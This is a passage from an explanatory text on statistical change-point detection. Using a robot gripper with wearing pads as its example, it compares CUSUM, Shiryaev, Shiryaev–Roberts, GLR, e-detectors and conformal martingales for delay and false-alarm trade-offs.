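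An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, also gives a chart memory. After each reading *x*, it replaces the old average *z* with *λx* + (1 − *λ*)*z*, where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1, so the influence of old readings fades gradually. On the fifteen readings described above, an EWMA with *λ* = 0.2 raised an alarm at the tenth, two readings before CUSUM. Averaged over many streams, EWMA and CUSUM are about equally fast at detecting a shift of one standard deviation. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) compared EWMA and Shewhart charts for a ratio of two measurements. When the ratio rose by 1–5%, the EWMA chart's delay was often 15–40% shorter, but for rises of 10% or more the two charts were about equal.

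*A Binary Control Chart to Detect Small Jumps* (2010) describes Shewhart's chart as weak at detecting shifts of 0.1 to 0.25 standard deviations. It describes the EWMA as better, but still unsatisfactory for very small shifts.

### Shiryaev's procedure: the probability that the change has happened

CUSUM doesn't use information about how often pads wear out, but the mathematician Albert Shiryaev's procedure does. In *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems*, Shiryaev (1963) studied how to detect a "disorder" that begins at an unknown moment. His procedure tracks the probability that the disorder has already begun and raises an alarm when that probability is high enough.

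The procedure needs a prior distribution for the time of the change. Shiryaev used a geometric distribution, in which the hazard rate *ρ* is the same at every step. The probability that the change comes at step *n* is then *ρ*(1 − *ρ*)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability of *n* − 1 steps without a change followed by a step with one.

Let *q* be the probability, given everything seen so far, that the change has happened. The robot updates *q* in two stages. Before it looks at the new outcome, it allows for the possibility that the pads wore out since the last grasp:

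*q*′ = *q* + (1 − *q*)*ρ*

It then applies Bayes' rule, using the new outcome's likelihood ratio *L*, which is 5 for a failure and 0.556 for a success:

*q* ← *q*′*L* / (*q*′*L* + 1 − *q*′)

Suppose the hazard rate is 1/1000. After the eighth grasp in the trace, *q* is 0.684. Allowing for wear since then raises it to 0.685, or odds of about 2.2 to 1. The ninth grasp fails, which multiplies the odds by 5 and raises *q* to 0.916. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot would raise its alarm at the same grasp as with CUSUM. With a threshold of 0.99, it would need two more failures.

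The first stage of the update serves much the same purpose as CUSUM's reset because it keeps *q* from falling far below the hazard rate. Even in a very long run of successes, *q* settles at about 0.00125, so a handful of failures can still raise it to a high level. Without this stage, each success would cut the odds of wear by almost half, and after a few hundred successes the robot would be practically certain that its pads could never be worn.

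The drawback is that the answer depends on the hazard rate. After the same nine grasps, the probability of wear is 99% if the hazard rate is 1/100, but only 52% if it is 1/10,000.

Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that the prior dominates when the observations carry little information. If a robot's sensor broke and gave no information about its grasps, every likelihood ratio would be 1 and *q* would rise with time alone. At a hazard rate of 1/1000, it would pass 0.8 after about 1,600 grasps. The robot would in effect be replacing its pads on a fixed schedule, which is sensible if the hazard rate is right and the robot can't inspect the pads.

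### Shiryaev–Roberts: when changes are very rare

Often nobody knows the hazard rate, except that it is low. Shiryaev's procedure can still be useful if we divide the odds of a change by *ρ*. Call the result *R*. The two-stage update then becomes a single formula, *R* ← (1 + *R*)*L*/(1 − *ρ*). As *ρ* approaches zero, the denominator approaches 1 and the hazard rate disappears:

*R* ← (1 + *R*)*L*

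This is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which starts at zero. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011) report in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* that Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts arrived at it independently, and they describe the limit as a uniform prior over all possible change times. No probability distribution can give the same positive probability to each of infinitely many times, so *R* is not a probability, and it can grow without bound.

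The 1 in the formula adds a new possible change time at each step, and *L* then updates all of them together. *R* is therefore the sum, over every possible change time *k*, of the product of likelihood ratios from observation *k* onwards. CUSUM uses the same products but keeps only the largest, and *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) identifies this use of a maximum instead of a sum as the difference between the two methods.

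For the gripper's nine grasps, the two statistics develop like this:

| Grasp | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | S | F | S | F | F | S | F | F | F |
| Shiryaev, *q* (hazard rate 1/1000) | 0.06% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 13% | 7.9% | 30% | 68% | 92% |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, *R* | 0.56 | 7.8 | 4.9 | 29 | 152 | 85 | 430 | 2,154 | 10,774 |

Wear just before grasp 2 contributes 4,823 of the final 10,774, and CUSUM counts only that term. The other eight possible change times contribute more than half of the total. If several change times fit the record about equally well, the sum includes the evidence for all of them.

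A robot that later learns its hazard rate can multiply *R* by that rate to get the approximate odds of wear, then convert them to a probability. At a rate of 1/1000, the odds after nine grasps are about 10.8 to 1, or 92%, which agrees with Shiryaev's procedure.

The methods differ in what they assume about the timing of the change and in what they report:

| Detector | Assumption about when the change comes | Output |
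|---|---|---|
| Shewhart's chart | None | Whether the latest point is outside the limits |
| CUSUM | None; it uses the best-fitting time | Log-likelihood ratio for that time, or zero if negative |
| Shiryaev | A known, constant hazard rate | Probability that the change has happened |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | Very rare, and equally likely at any time | Sum of likelihood ratios over all possible times |

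Each method except Shewhart's chart also needs the probabilities of outcomes after the change, which a robot rarely has in advance. CUSUM, Shiryaev's procedure and Shiryaev–Roberts are all provably optimal, but under different definitions of delay and false alarms.

### A shift too small to see

These methods can detect a change even when each reading is only weak evidence of it. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a stream like the one mentioned earlier, in which the mean of normally distributed readings rises from 0 to 0.1 while the standard deviation stays at 1. The change happens at step 500. Shiryaev's statistic stays close to zero before the change, then climbs towards 1. It crosses a threshold of 0.8 at about step 1,000, some 500 readings after the change.

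A single reading provides little evidence of a change here. A reading *x* has a log-likelihood ratio of 0.1*x* − 0.005. Even a reading of 3 adds just 0.295, although readings from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 exceed 3 only about once in 740. After the change, each reading adds 0.005 on average, so 500 readings add about 2.5.

Xie and colleagues run CUSUM on a stream with the same shift at the same step. With a threshold of 2, it raises an alarm 60 readings after the change. With a threshold of 1, it gives a false alarm at step 112. Each plot shows a single random stream, and the thresholds for CUSUM and Shiryaev's procedure allow different rates of false alarms, so the delay of 60 doesn't show that CUSUM is eight times faster.

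The result was also lucky. Bourazas gives an approximation for CUSUM's average waiting times. With a threshold of 2, it puts the average delay at about 250 readings if the sum is at zero when the change comes. The false alarm at step 112 was not unusual, because with a threshold of 1 the same approximation gives an average of one false alarm about every 190 readings.

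## How quickly can a change be noticed at a given false-alarm rate?

A detection delay means little unless we also know how often the detector gives false alarms. Statisticians measure both delay and false alarms in several ways, and the best detector depends on which measures they choose.

### Measuring false alarms

The most common measure of the false-alarm rate is the mean time to false alarm, the average number of observations before an alarm if nothing ever changes. This average doesn't show how much the time to a false alarm varies. A detector might give a false alarm at the first grasp half of the time and after 20,000 grasps the other half. Its mean time would be about 10,000 grasps, but it would be too unreliable to use.

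Polunchenko and Tartakovsky argue that the mean time to a false alarm is an adequate summary only if the waiting time is roughly geometric, so that a false alarm is equally likely at every step. When observations are independent, the waiting time for the usual detectors approaches a geometric distribution as false alarms become rare. The chance of a false alarm within *T* steps is then about 1 − exp(−*T*/mean). If a robot makes 1,000 grasps a day and its detector averages 10,000 grasps before a false alarm, the chance of a false alarm on the first day is 9.5%.

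When observations depend on one another, the waiting time until a false alarm may not be geometric. One can instead limit the probability of a false alarm within any window of a given length, which is generally stricter than requiring a long mean time before a false alarm.

Shiryaev used the probability of false alarm, the probability that the alarm comes before the change. His procedure makes this easy to control. If the robot waits until the probability of wear reaches 0.99, an alarm has at most a 1% chance of being false, as long as the hazard rate is right.

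### Measuring delay

If the hazard rate is known, we can average the delay over all the times when the change might come. Veeravalli and Banerjee count a false alarm as a delay of zero in this average, so a detector that gives many false alarms can have a short average delay. The average delay is therefore only useful alongside the probability of false alarm.

Without a hazard rate, there is no single average delay, because the delay depends on when the change comes. In 1985, Moshe Pollak proposed calculating the average delay for each possible change point, using only the cases with no earlier false alarm, and reporting the longest of these averages. Gary Lorden's 1971 measure is harsher because it also assumes the least favourable observations before the change. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky consider it too pessimistic and prefer Pollak's.

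George Moustakides interpreted the three delays as games against an opponent who decides when the change happens, as Veeravalli and Banerjee explain. An opponent who sees every observation can cause Lorden's worst-case delay by waiting for the worst moment. An opponent who knows only how well the detector performs can cause Pollak's delay. If the opponent must draw the time from a fixed distribution, the result is Shiryaev's average delay. No opponent chooses when the gripper's rubber pads wear out, so Lorden's measure is stricter than necessary for the gripper. It would better suit a detector of computer intrusions if the intruder can see the same data.

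For CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, the two worst-case delays are equal. Both statistics start at zero and never fall below it, so the average delay is longest when the change occurs at the first observation. Researchers can therefore measure either delay by simulating only that case.

### The limit: log of the mean time, divided by KL

When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible worst-case delay is approximately

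log(mean time to false alarm) / KL divergence.

Xie and colleagues credit the lower bound for Lorden's delay to Lorden and the one for Pollak's delay to Tze Leung Lai. The result is asymptotic, meaning that the ratio of the shortest possible delay to this formula approaches 1 as the mean time to a false alarm grows.

CUSUM can achieve this delay because, after the change, its sum rises on average by the KL divergence at each observation, so it reaches a threshold *b* after about *b*/KL observations. It remains to show that false alarms are rare enough, meaning that the mean time to a false alarm is at least e*ᵇ*.

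A short proof uses the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic *R*. When nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio *L* averages exactly 1 (for a sound gripper, 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.556 = 1), so the update *R* ← (1 + *R*)*L* raises *R* by 1 per grasp on average. By a theorem on random processes of this kind, the average value of *R* at a false alarm equals the average number of grasps before it. *R* must have reached its threshold by then, so the average number of grasps before a false alarm is at least the threshold. CUSUM keeps only the largest of the terms that *R* adds up, so it can't reach the equivalent threshold sooner.

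A cleverer detector can't do much better, because records typical of a change also occur by chance without one. A typical record of 14 grasps with worn pads has seven successes and seven failures. This record is about 1,300 times less probable with a sound gripper, but it will still occur from time to time. A detector that reliably responds to such records after a change must also respond to them when nothing has changed. In general, a typical record of *d* observations after a change is about exp(*d* × KL divergence) times less probable without one. If a detector usually needed far fewer observations than the formula gives, these chance records would cause false alarms more often than the given false-alarm rate allows. Lai's proof makes this argument precise.

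### What the limit means for the gripper

The table applies the formula with a CUSUM threshold of 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. This threshold guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least about 1,000 grasps. Each row assumes that the robot knows the post-change success rate.

| Success rate falls from 0.9 to | KL divergence | Approximate delay (grasps) | Extra delay to halve false alarms |
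|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.044 | 155 | 16 |
| 0.88 | 0.002 | 3,300 | 330 |

The size of the change affects the detection delay far more than the false-alarm rate does. A fall in the success rate to 0.8 takes eleven times as long to detect as a fall to 0.5. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 4.5 grasps to the delay in detecting the fall to 0.5. With the rule that counts consecutive failures, the same reduction in false alarms roughly doubles the delay.

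These first-order figures ignore overshoot, the amount by which the sum passes the threshold when it crosses it. They also ignore the resets to zero, which shorten the delay. For the fall to 0.5, the two errors nearly cancel, and an exact calculation gives an average of 13.7 grasps if the sum is at zero when the pads wear out.

The guarantee on false alarms is very conservative, since the exact mean time between them at this threshold is about 7,300 grasps, not 1,000. The rule of three failures in a row also takes 14 grasps to detect worn pads, but it gives a false alarm every 1,110 grasps on average. CUSUM is equally fast and gives about one-seventh as many false alarms.

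For the fall to 0.8, a threshold of 6.9 gives a mean time to a false alarm of tens of thousands of grasps. A robot that can tolerate a false alarm every 1,000 grasps could therefore lower the threshold and detect the change much sooner than the table shows. The formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare, and the fainter the change, the rarer they must be.

In Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations, the first-order formula underestimated the average delay by about four readings even as the delay grew, so its relative error shrank. They tested Shiryaev's procedure on normally distributed readings whose mean rose by one standard deviation, a change with a KL divergence of 0.5. With a false-alarm probability of about 1 in 1,800, the average delay was 18.6 readings, while the formula gives 14.7. When false alarms were a hundred times rarer, the average delay was 27.6 readings, while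 the formula gives 23.7.

If the KL divergence is zero, observations contain no evidence of the change. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) proves that the delay must then grow at least in proportion to the mean time to false alarm. At the other extreme, a change may produce an outcome that was impossible before. The robot can then raise an alarm only when it sees that outcome, and never give a false alarm. If worn pads made a noise on one grasp in 20 that unworn pads never made, the average wait would be 20 grasps, however strict the limit on false alarms.

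### Which detector is best?

The table lists the measure that each detector optimizes:

| Detector | What it optimizes | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Shiryaev's procedure | Average delay for a given probability of false alarm, with a known, constant hazard rate | Shiryaev, early 1960s |
| CUSUM | Lorden's delay for a given mean time to false alarm | Lorden in 1971 for rare false alarms; Moustakides in 1986 for any mean time |
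| Shiryaev–Roberts with a random starting value | Pollak's delay, with a gap from the optimum that vanishes as false alarms become rare | Pollak, 1985 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, restarted after every false alarm | Average delay for a change in the distant future | Pollak and Tartakovsky, 2009 |
| Shewhart's chart | Probability of an alarm at the very observation where the change occurs | Pollak and Krieger, among others |

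These proofs assume independent observations with known probabilities before and after the change. Lai extended the theory to dependent observations and showed that a generalized CUSUM still reaches the limit when false alarms are rare. According to Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, nobody had found an exactly optimal detector for Pollak's measure by 2011.

In Shiryaev's proof, each observation leads to a choice between stopping, which risks a false alarm, and continuing, which risks another step of delay. The choice depends on the record only through the probability that the change has happened. As that probability rises, stopping is less likely to be a false alarm and continuing is more likely to add delay, so the best rule is to stop when the probability reaches a fixed level.

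*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* used a simulation to compare CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts and two versions of Shiryaev's procedure, each set to a mean time to false alarm of 1,000 observations. The change was a rise of half a standard deviation in the mean of normal readings. All four methods were slowest when the change came at the first observation, and CUSUM was the fastest of them in that case. The others were often faster for later changes, so the ranking depends on which delay is measured. Shiryaev–Roberts might therefore suit a robot that is likely to work for a long time before its pads wear out.

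CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts have similar delays when false alarms are rare, because both delays have the same leading term, log(mean time to a false alarm)/KL. Knowing the hazard rate doesn't help much either if the change is easy to see. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that for Shiryaev's procedure the divisor becomes KL + |log(1 − *ρ*)|, where *ρ* is the hazard rate. A hazard rate of 1/1000 adds only 0.001, which is negligible when KL is 0.511 but shortens the delay by about a third when the success rate falls only to 0.88.

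### Choosing a threshold from costs

Nothing in the theory says how many false alarms are acceptable, which depends on what they cost. Suppose that each false alarm costs *L*, each step of delay costs *c*, and changes occur at a rate of *r* per step. If the mean time to false alarm is *A*, the average cost per step is about

*L*/*A* + *r* × *c* × log(*A*)/KL.

The first term falls as *A* increases, and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best mean time:

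*A* = *L* × KL / (*r* × *c*).

For example, suppose an unnecessary technician visit costs $20, worn pads waste $1 per grasp, and pads last 10,000 grasps on average. If the grasp success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the best mean time between false alarms is 20 × 0.511 / (0.0001 × 1), or about 102,000 grasps. The CUSUM threshold that guarantees this mean time is its natural logarithm, about 11.5, and the detection delay is about 23 grasps.

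The robot will then have about one false alarm for every ten worn pads, which costs about $2 per worn pad. Waiting for one more unit of evidence also costs about $2 (*c*/KL). These two costs must be equal at the best threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.01 would make false alarms about 1% rarer, saving 2 cents per worn pad, but would add 2 cents' worth of delay.

Shiryaev's procedure leads to the same balance. Veeravalli and Banerjee write his problem as minimizing the average delay plus a penalty for a false alarm, here equal to 20 grasps of delay. The first-order formula gives a best false-alarm probability of about 10%, so the robot should call the technician when the probability of wear reaches about 90%.

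Errors in the estimated costs do less harm if they make the threshold too high than too low, because a high threshold adds a few grasps of delay, while a low one causes many more false alarms. At the best setting, false alarms and delays together cost about $24.50 per worn pad. The total rises to about $27 if the mean time between false alarms is ten times too long, and to about $38 if it is ten times too short.

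The formula is approximate and assumes that false alarms are rare, that the delay is short compared with the time between changes, and that the technician fixes worn pads at once. If it gives a mean time of only a few grasps, the robot's pads should probably be inspected on a schedule instead.

It also assumes that every step of delay does the same harm, which is wrong if the damage compounds, as when one fault in a power network triggers others. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* describes a solution that Vincent Poor published in 1998. If each step multiplies the growing penalty by *β*, the best detector is a modified CUSUM that adds log *β* to every log-likelihood ratio. When *β* is greater than 1, the sum rises faster and the alarm comes sooner.

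### Watching many signals at once

A warehouse with *m* grippers can run a separate CUSUM on each. If they all use the same threshold, the combined false-alarm rate is about *m* times that of a single gripper. To bring it back down to the single-gripper rate, each threshold must rise by log *m*.

For ten grippers, log *m* is 2.3, which adds 4.5 grasps to the delay in detecting a fall to 0.5. For 1,000 grippers, log *m* is 6.9, which doubles the delay from 14 to 27 grasps. The added delay from watching a thousand signals is therefore acceptable if the change is easy to see in the one signal it affects.

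If a change affects several independent signals, their KL divergences add. Ten grippers that wear out together provide ten times as much evidence per round of grasps as one. A detector that sums evidence across the grippers can use all of this evidence, whereas ten separate detectors must each reach the threshold from one gripper's evidence.

The signals that will change are usually not known in advance. In principle, a detector could run a CUSUM for every subset of signals, but 100 signals have about 10³⁰ subsets. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* describes a method that needs less computation. It runs one CUSUM per signal and compares their sum with a threshold. This works even if the signals change at somewhat different times, though it is less precise than considering every subset.

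The task becomes harder if the size of the change in each signal is also unknown. The limit on the delay then has a second term in its numerator, (*K*/2) × log log(mean time), where *K* is the number of unknown sizes. With 100 signals and a mean time of 1,000, this term is about 97, compared with 6.9 for the first term. The comparison indicates how much harder the task becomes, but the formula can't give a reliable delay because it leaves out a constant that may also be large.

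In simulations with 100 signals, the best method depended on how many changed. The total KL divergence stayed the same as the number of affected signals varied from 1 to 100. Methods that ignore weak evidence in individual signals were fastest when few signals changed. A method that estimated the sizes of all the changes together and shrank the estimates towards a common value became more competitive when most signals changed.

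If each alarm sends a technician to one gripper, the warehouse's managers may care most about the share of visits that are unnecessary. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false. If no gripper ever wears out, every alarm is false, so a 5% limit on this rate allows at most a 5% chance of any alarm, however long the grippers run. Detectors that meet this condition raise their thresholds over time and can be very slow to detect a late change.

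### Avoiding any false alarm during a limited run

Some agents need a high probability of completing a run without any false alarms. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) gives the example of learning algorithms that restart whenever they detect a change. A false alarm makes such an algorithm needlessly discard what it has learned.

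Suppose the gripper will make 10,000 grasps and should have at most a 1% chance of a false alarm among them. By the exponential formula, the mean time to false alarm must be about 1,000,000 grasps. The threshold is then 13.8, and the delay is about 27 grasps. In general, the threshold is log *T* + log(1/*δ*), where *T* is the length of the run and *δ* is the allowed probability of a false alarm. Doubling the length of the run therefore adds as much delay as halving the allowed probability.

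Huang and Veeravalli prove that the delay must grow in this way for any detector. Instead of the average delay, they use latency, the number of steps within which the detector must raise the alarm with a chosen high probability, whenever the change comes. For long runs, their lower bound on the latency is approximately

[log *T* + log(1/*δ*) + log(1 − *δ* − *ε*)] / *K*,

where *ε* is the allowed probability of exceeding the latency. Here *K* is the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio after the change, which is always larger than the KL divergence. For the gripper it is 1.02, twice the KL divergence.

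With a constant threshold, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts are certain to give a false alarm eventually, so a constant threshold is unsuitable when the length of the run is unknown. Huang and Veeravalli let the threshold rise with the logarithm of time. This keeps the total probability of false alarm below *δ* for a run of any length, and the latency still grows only with log *T*.

The paper's lower bound on latency is far below the latency it guarantees for its version of CUSUM. For a run of 10,000 grasps, with *δ* and *ε* both at 1%, the lower bound is about 14 grasps and the guarantee is about 97. These bounds establish how latency grows with the length of the run, but they are too loose to predict the latency of a particular gripper.

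Later work assumes only that the probabilities lie within known sets. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, show that the limit has the same form, except that the divisor is the smallest KL divergence of the new distribution from any possible old distribution. If the robot knows only that its success rate used to be at least 0.85, the divisor for a fall to 0.5 drops from 0.511 to 0.337, so the delay at a mean time to false alarm of 1,000 grasps rises from 14 grasps to about 21.

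A robot may not know which success rates count as normal. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, study detectors that require neither the old distribution nor the new one to be known. They tested one on normally distributed readings whose mean rose by one standard deviation after 500 observations, with a mean time to false alarm of at least 1,000 observations. The average delay was 17.3 observations, compared with 13.8 by the log-over-KL formula and 28.5 for an earlier method. With 500 readings from before the change to learn from, the lack of advance knowledge of the distributions added little delay.

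Limiting the probability of a false alarm over an unlimited lifetime requires more evidence. Saha and Ramdas find that the increase is roughly the logarithm of the change time. If the gripper wears out after 10,000 grasps, the detector needs another 9.2 units of evidence, which takes 18 more grasps for a fall to 0.5. They also prove that this logarithmic increase is unavoidable if the detector must work for changes at any time over a long period.

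An early change may never be detected. Suppose wear lowers a robot gripper's success rate from 0.9 to 0.5 after only five grasps, and the robot knows neither rate. The gripper's record will look almost the same as that of a gripper that always succeeded half of the time. If the detector's chance of ever giving a false alarm must be at most 1 in 1,000, then by Saha and Ramdas's bound its chance of ever detecting the wear is at most 37%.

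## What if the noise and the change are not known in advance?

The gripper's CUSUM relies on two success rates that a robot may not know, 0.9 with sound pads and 0.5 with worn ones. An error in the rate for worn pads usually delays the alarm, while an error in the rate for sound pads can make false alarms many times more frequent than the threshold should allow.

### A detector built for the wrong change

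Suppose the CUSUM is designed to detect a fall to 0.5, but the pads wear only enough to lower the success rate to 0.8. A failure still adds 1.609 and a success subtracts 0.588, so the sum changes by an average of 0.2 × 1.609 − 0.8 × 0.588 = −0.148 per grasp. Because the sum still drifts downwards after the change, the alarm goes off only after an unlucky streak of failures. With a threshold of 6.9, this takes about 200 grasps, roughly twice as long as a CUSUM designed for a fall to 0.8 would take with the same rate of false alarms. The sum drifts upwards only if the success rate falls below 0.73.

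The generalized likelihood ratio, or GLR, avoids the guess by trying every possible new distribution as well as every possible change time. Its statistic after *n* observations is

max over *k* and *θ* of log[*f_θ*(*xₖ*)/*f*₀(*xₖ*)] + … + log[*f_θ*(*xₙ*)/*f*₀(*xₙ*)],

where *f*₀ is the old distribution and *f_θ* is a candidate for the new one. For the gripper, the best candidate for any stretch of grasps is the success rate in that stretch. If *m* grasps have a success rate *s* below 0.9, their sum is *m* times the KL divergence of *s* from 0.9. In the nine-grasp record used earlier (SFSFFSFFF), the largest sum starts at grasp 2, because only two of the last eight grasps succeeded. It comes to 9.5, compared with 8.5 for the CUSUM built for a fall to 0.5.

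Fitting the success rate to the data also raises the statistic when nothing has changed. After three failures in a row, the best-fitting success rate is 0 and the sum is 3 × log(1/0.1), or 6.9. A GLR detector with a threshold of 6.9 therefore gives false alarms at least as often as a rule that signals a change after three failures in a row, which averages one false alarm every 1,110 grasps. The CUSUM with the same threshold averages one every 7,300. The GLR detector needs a higher threshold to match the CUSUM's false alarm rate, so it takes longer to detect a real change.

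In theory the extra delay is modest. By the limit given earlier for changes of unknown size, one unknown number adds ½ log log(mean time to false alarm) to the evidence required. For a mean time of 1,000 grasps this is 0.97, which takes about 2 more grasps to gather after a fall to 0.5 and 22 more after a fall to 0.8. These figures are approximate because the formula leaves out a constant.

### Limiting the search to a window

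Computation is a bigger obstacle. CUSUM needs one addition per grasp, but the GLR needs more work per grasp as the record grows, because each new grasp can change the best-fitting success rate for every possible change time. Window-limited versions of the GLR, whose theory Lai extended, limit this work by considering only change times within the last *w* observations.

*Sequential Change Diagnosis Revisited and the Adaptive Matrix CuSum* (2022), citing Lai, notes that the window must be long enough for the detector to reach its threshold within it. The window's length therefore limits which changes the robot can reliably detect. With a threshold of 6.9 and a window of 50 grasps, each grasp must supply 0.138 units of evidence on average, so the success rate must fall to about 0.71 or lower. A fall to 0.8 supplies only 2.2 units in 50 grasps, so the robot would detect it only by luck.

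*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) uses the window only to estimate the new distribution. For each grasp, the robot computes the log-likelihood ratio as if the current estimate were correct, adds it to an ordinary CUSUM, and then updates the estimate. If 12 of its last 20 grasps succeeded, it estimates a success rate of 0.6. A failure on the next grasp adds log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39, and a success subtracts 0.41.

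This window can be much shorter than the delay, because the running sum keeps older evidence. The three researchers prove that the delay still approaches log(mean time)/KL as false alarms become rare, as long as the window grows more slowly than the logarithm of the mean time. They assume that the old distribution is known and is not a candidate for the new one. The robot should therefore cap its estimate at, say, 0.88. Without a cap, 20 successes in a row would give an estimate of 1, and the next failure would send the sum to minus infinity before the reset.

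### Averaging over possible changes

A mixture detector averages over the candidates instead of choosing the best one. The robot can run a separate Shiryaev–Roberts statistic *R* for each of *K* possible new success rates and raise an alarm when their average reaches the threshold:

*M* = (*R*₁ + … + *R_K*)/*K*.

With sound pads, each *R* rises by 1 per grasp on average, and so does *M*. A threshold of 1,000 therefore still guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least 1,000 grasps. Using the largest *R* instead of the average would lose this guarantee.

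When the robot doesn't know the new rate, the detector needs at most log *K* more evidence, because *M* is at least 1/*K* of the *R* for the correct candidate. With four candidates, that is at most 1.39 units, or 2.7 extra grasps if the rate falls to 0.5 and 31 if it falls to 0.8.

If the new rate could be anything in a range, the candidates have to cover it. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, show how to space and weight them, and derive upper bounds on the worst-case average delay. For the gripper, their formulas give these bounds at a mean time to false alarm of at least 1,000 grasps:

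| Success rate falls from 0.9 to | Bound if the new rate is known | Bound if it could be anything from 0.4 to 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 grasps | 29 grasps |
| 0.7 | 62 grasps | 96 grasps |
| 0.8 | 210 grasps | 330 grasps |

Not knowing the new rate raises each bound by a little over half. The bounds are loose, since a CUSUM given the new rate takes only 13.7 grasps on average to detect a fall to 0.5. About 60 candidates are enough here, and each has a one-line update. If the smallest possible change is unknown, the robot can add candidates for smaller and smaller changes as its record grows. Bayesian online change-point detection, described in the next section, also averages over the unknowns.

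### Betting that something has changed

Mixtures handle an unknown change but still require the old distribution to be known. An e-detector relaxes that requirement. Shin and colleagues explain the e-detector as a betting game.

Suppose a new bettor arrives before every grasp with $1 and bets it all that a change has occurred. Each failure multiplies the bettors' money by 5, and each success multiplies it by 0.556. Their total is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic *R*. If the alarm is set to go off when the total reaches $1,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 grasps.

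The bets are exactly fair if the chance of failure is 0.1. If it is lower, the bettors lose on average, so the guarantee still holds. Once the pads wear out, the bets favour the bettors, and their money grows exponentially.

An e-detector has to meet only the condition that the guarantee needs. Under every distribution that counts as "no change", the statistic's average at whatever moment the robot stops must not exceed the average number of observations made by then. The success rate of a sound gripper can therefore vary and depend on earlier grasps, as long as it stays between 0.9 and 1 whatever has happened before. A batch of oily parts would break this requirement by pushing the success rate below 0.9.

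Shin and colleagues applied the method to the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team whose results were too irregular to fit any standard distribution. They assumed only that no game would end with a margin above 80 points, and that the team's average margin before a change was at most −1. They set the detector to run for an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm. It raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned.

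### Ranks instead of probabilities

Conformal test martingales don't require a description of the old distribution. They test only whether the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Observations drawn independently from the same distribution are exchangeable, whatever that distribution is.

The method gives each observation a numerical score, such as a model's prediction error, and ranks it among all scores so far. The rank, called a conformal p-value, is

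*p* = (number of lower scores + *u* × number of equal scores)/*n*,

where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties, and the observation counts as equal to itself. If the observations are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A bettor can therefore make no systematic profit by betting on where the next one will fall.

In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) multiply the bettor's money by 1 + *ε*(*p* − 0.5) at each step. An *ε* of 1 is a bet on high ranks, −1 is a bet on low ranks, and 0 is no bet. Their bettor starts with a third of the money on each of these options and redistributes 1% of it among them at every step. If the observations are exchangeable, the probability that $1 ever grows to $100 is at most 1%, by Ville's inequality. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) adds the condition that the decision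 to stop must depend only on the p-values. An engineer who looks at the raw data and stops when something seems odd loses the guarantee.

This generality slows detection. Suppose a gripper failure scores 1 and a success 0. After a long record with sound pads, failures rank in the top tenth and successes below it. A bet on high ranks then multiplies the money by about 1.45 for a failure, whereas the likelihood ratio multiplies it by 5. After the success rate falls to 0.5, the logarithm of the money rises by an average of only 0.14 per grasp, compared with 0.511 for the likelihood ratio, so the same threshold takes nearly four times as long to reach. A sharper bet would reach it sooner, but choosing one requires some idea of what the change will look like.

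The choice of score matters just as much. Vovk and colleagues trained programs to predict the quality of white wines, then switched the stream to red wines. With a conformal version of CUSUM, the median delay in detecting the switch was 55 wines when the score was the signed prediction error of a neural network, and 88 when they dropped the sign. With another prediction method and unsigned errors, the delay was 721. The shortest delay, 29 wines, came from a score that measured how far each wine's chemistry was from that of the nearest training wine, without using quality.

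In some runs, the bettor's money stopped growing partway through the red wines. Each wine's rank is relative to all earlier wines, so after enough red wines, another one no longer looks unusual.

During a long quiet period, the bettor slowly loses money and must win it back before an alarm is possible. In CUSUM, the reset solves this problem. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) gives an example in which the delay is at least about 9% of the time before the change. At that rate, a robot whose pads lasted 100,000 grasps would need at least about 9,000 more to notice the wear. The paper's remedy is to start a new bettor at every possible change time. In a simulation with normal readings, this shortened the median delay by a factor of up to about 350.

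The detector can also learn its score from recent ranks instead of using a fixed one. When the change comes late enough, the detector's delay approaches the classical limit, log(mean time to a false alarm)/KL, even though neither distribution is known in advance. If the probability of ever giving a false alarm must stay below a fixed level, the delay approaches log(change time)/KL instead.

### Changes that a score cannot show

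No betting method can recover information lost when observations are converted to scores. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the KL divergence between the old and new distributions of the scores is never greater than that between the old and new distributions of the observations. The two divergences are equal only if the score preserves the likelihood ratio.

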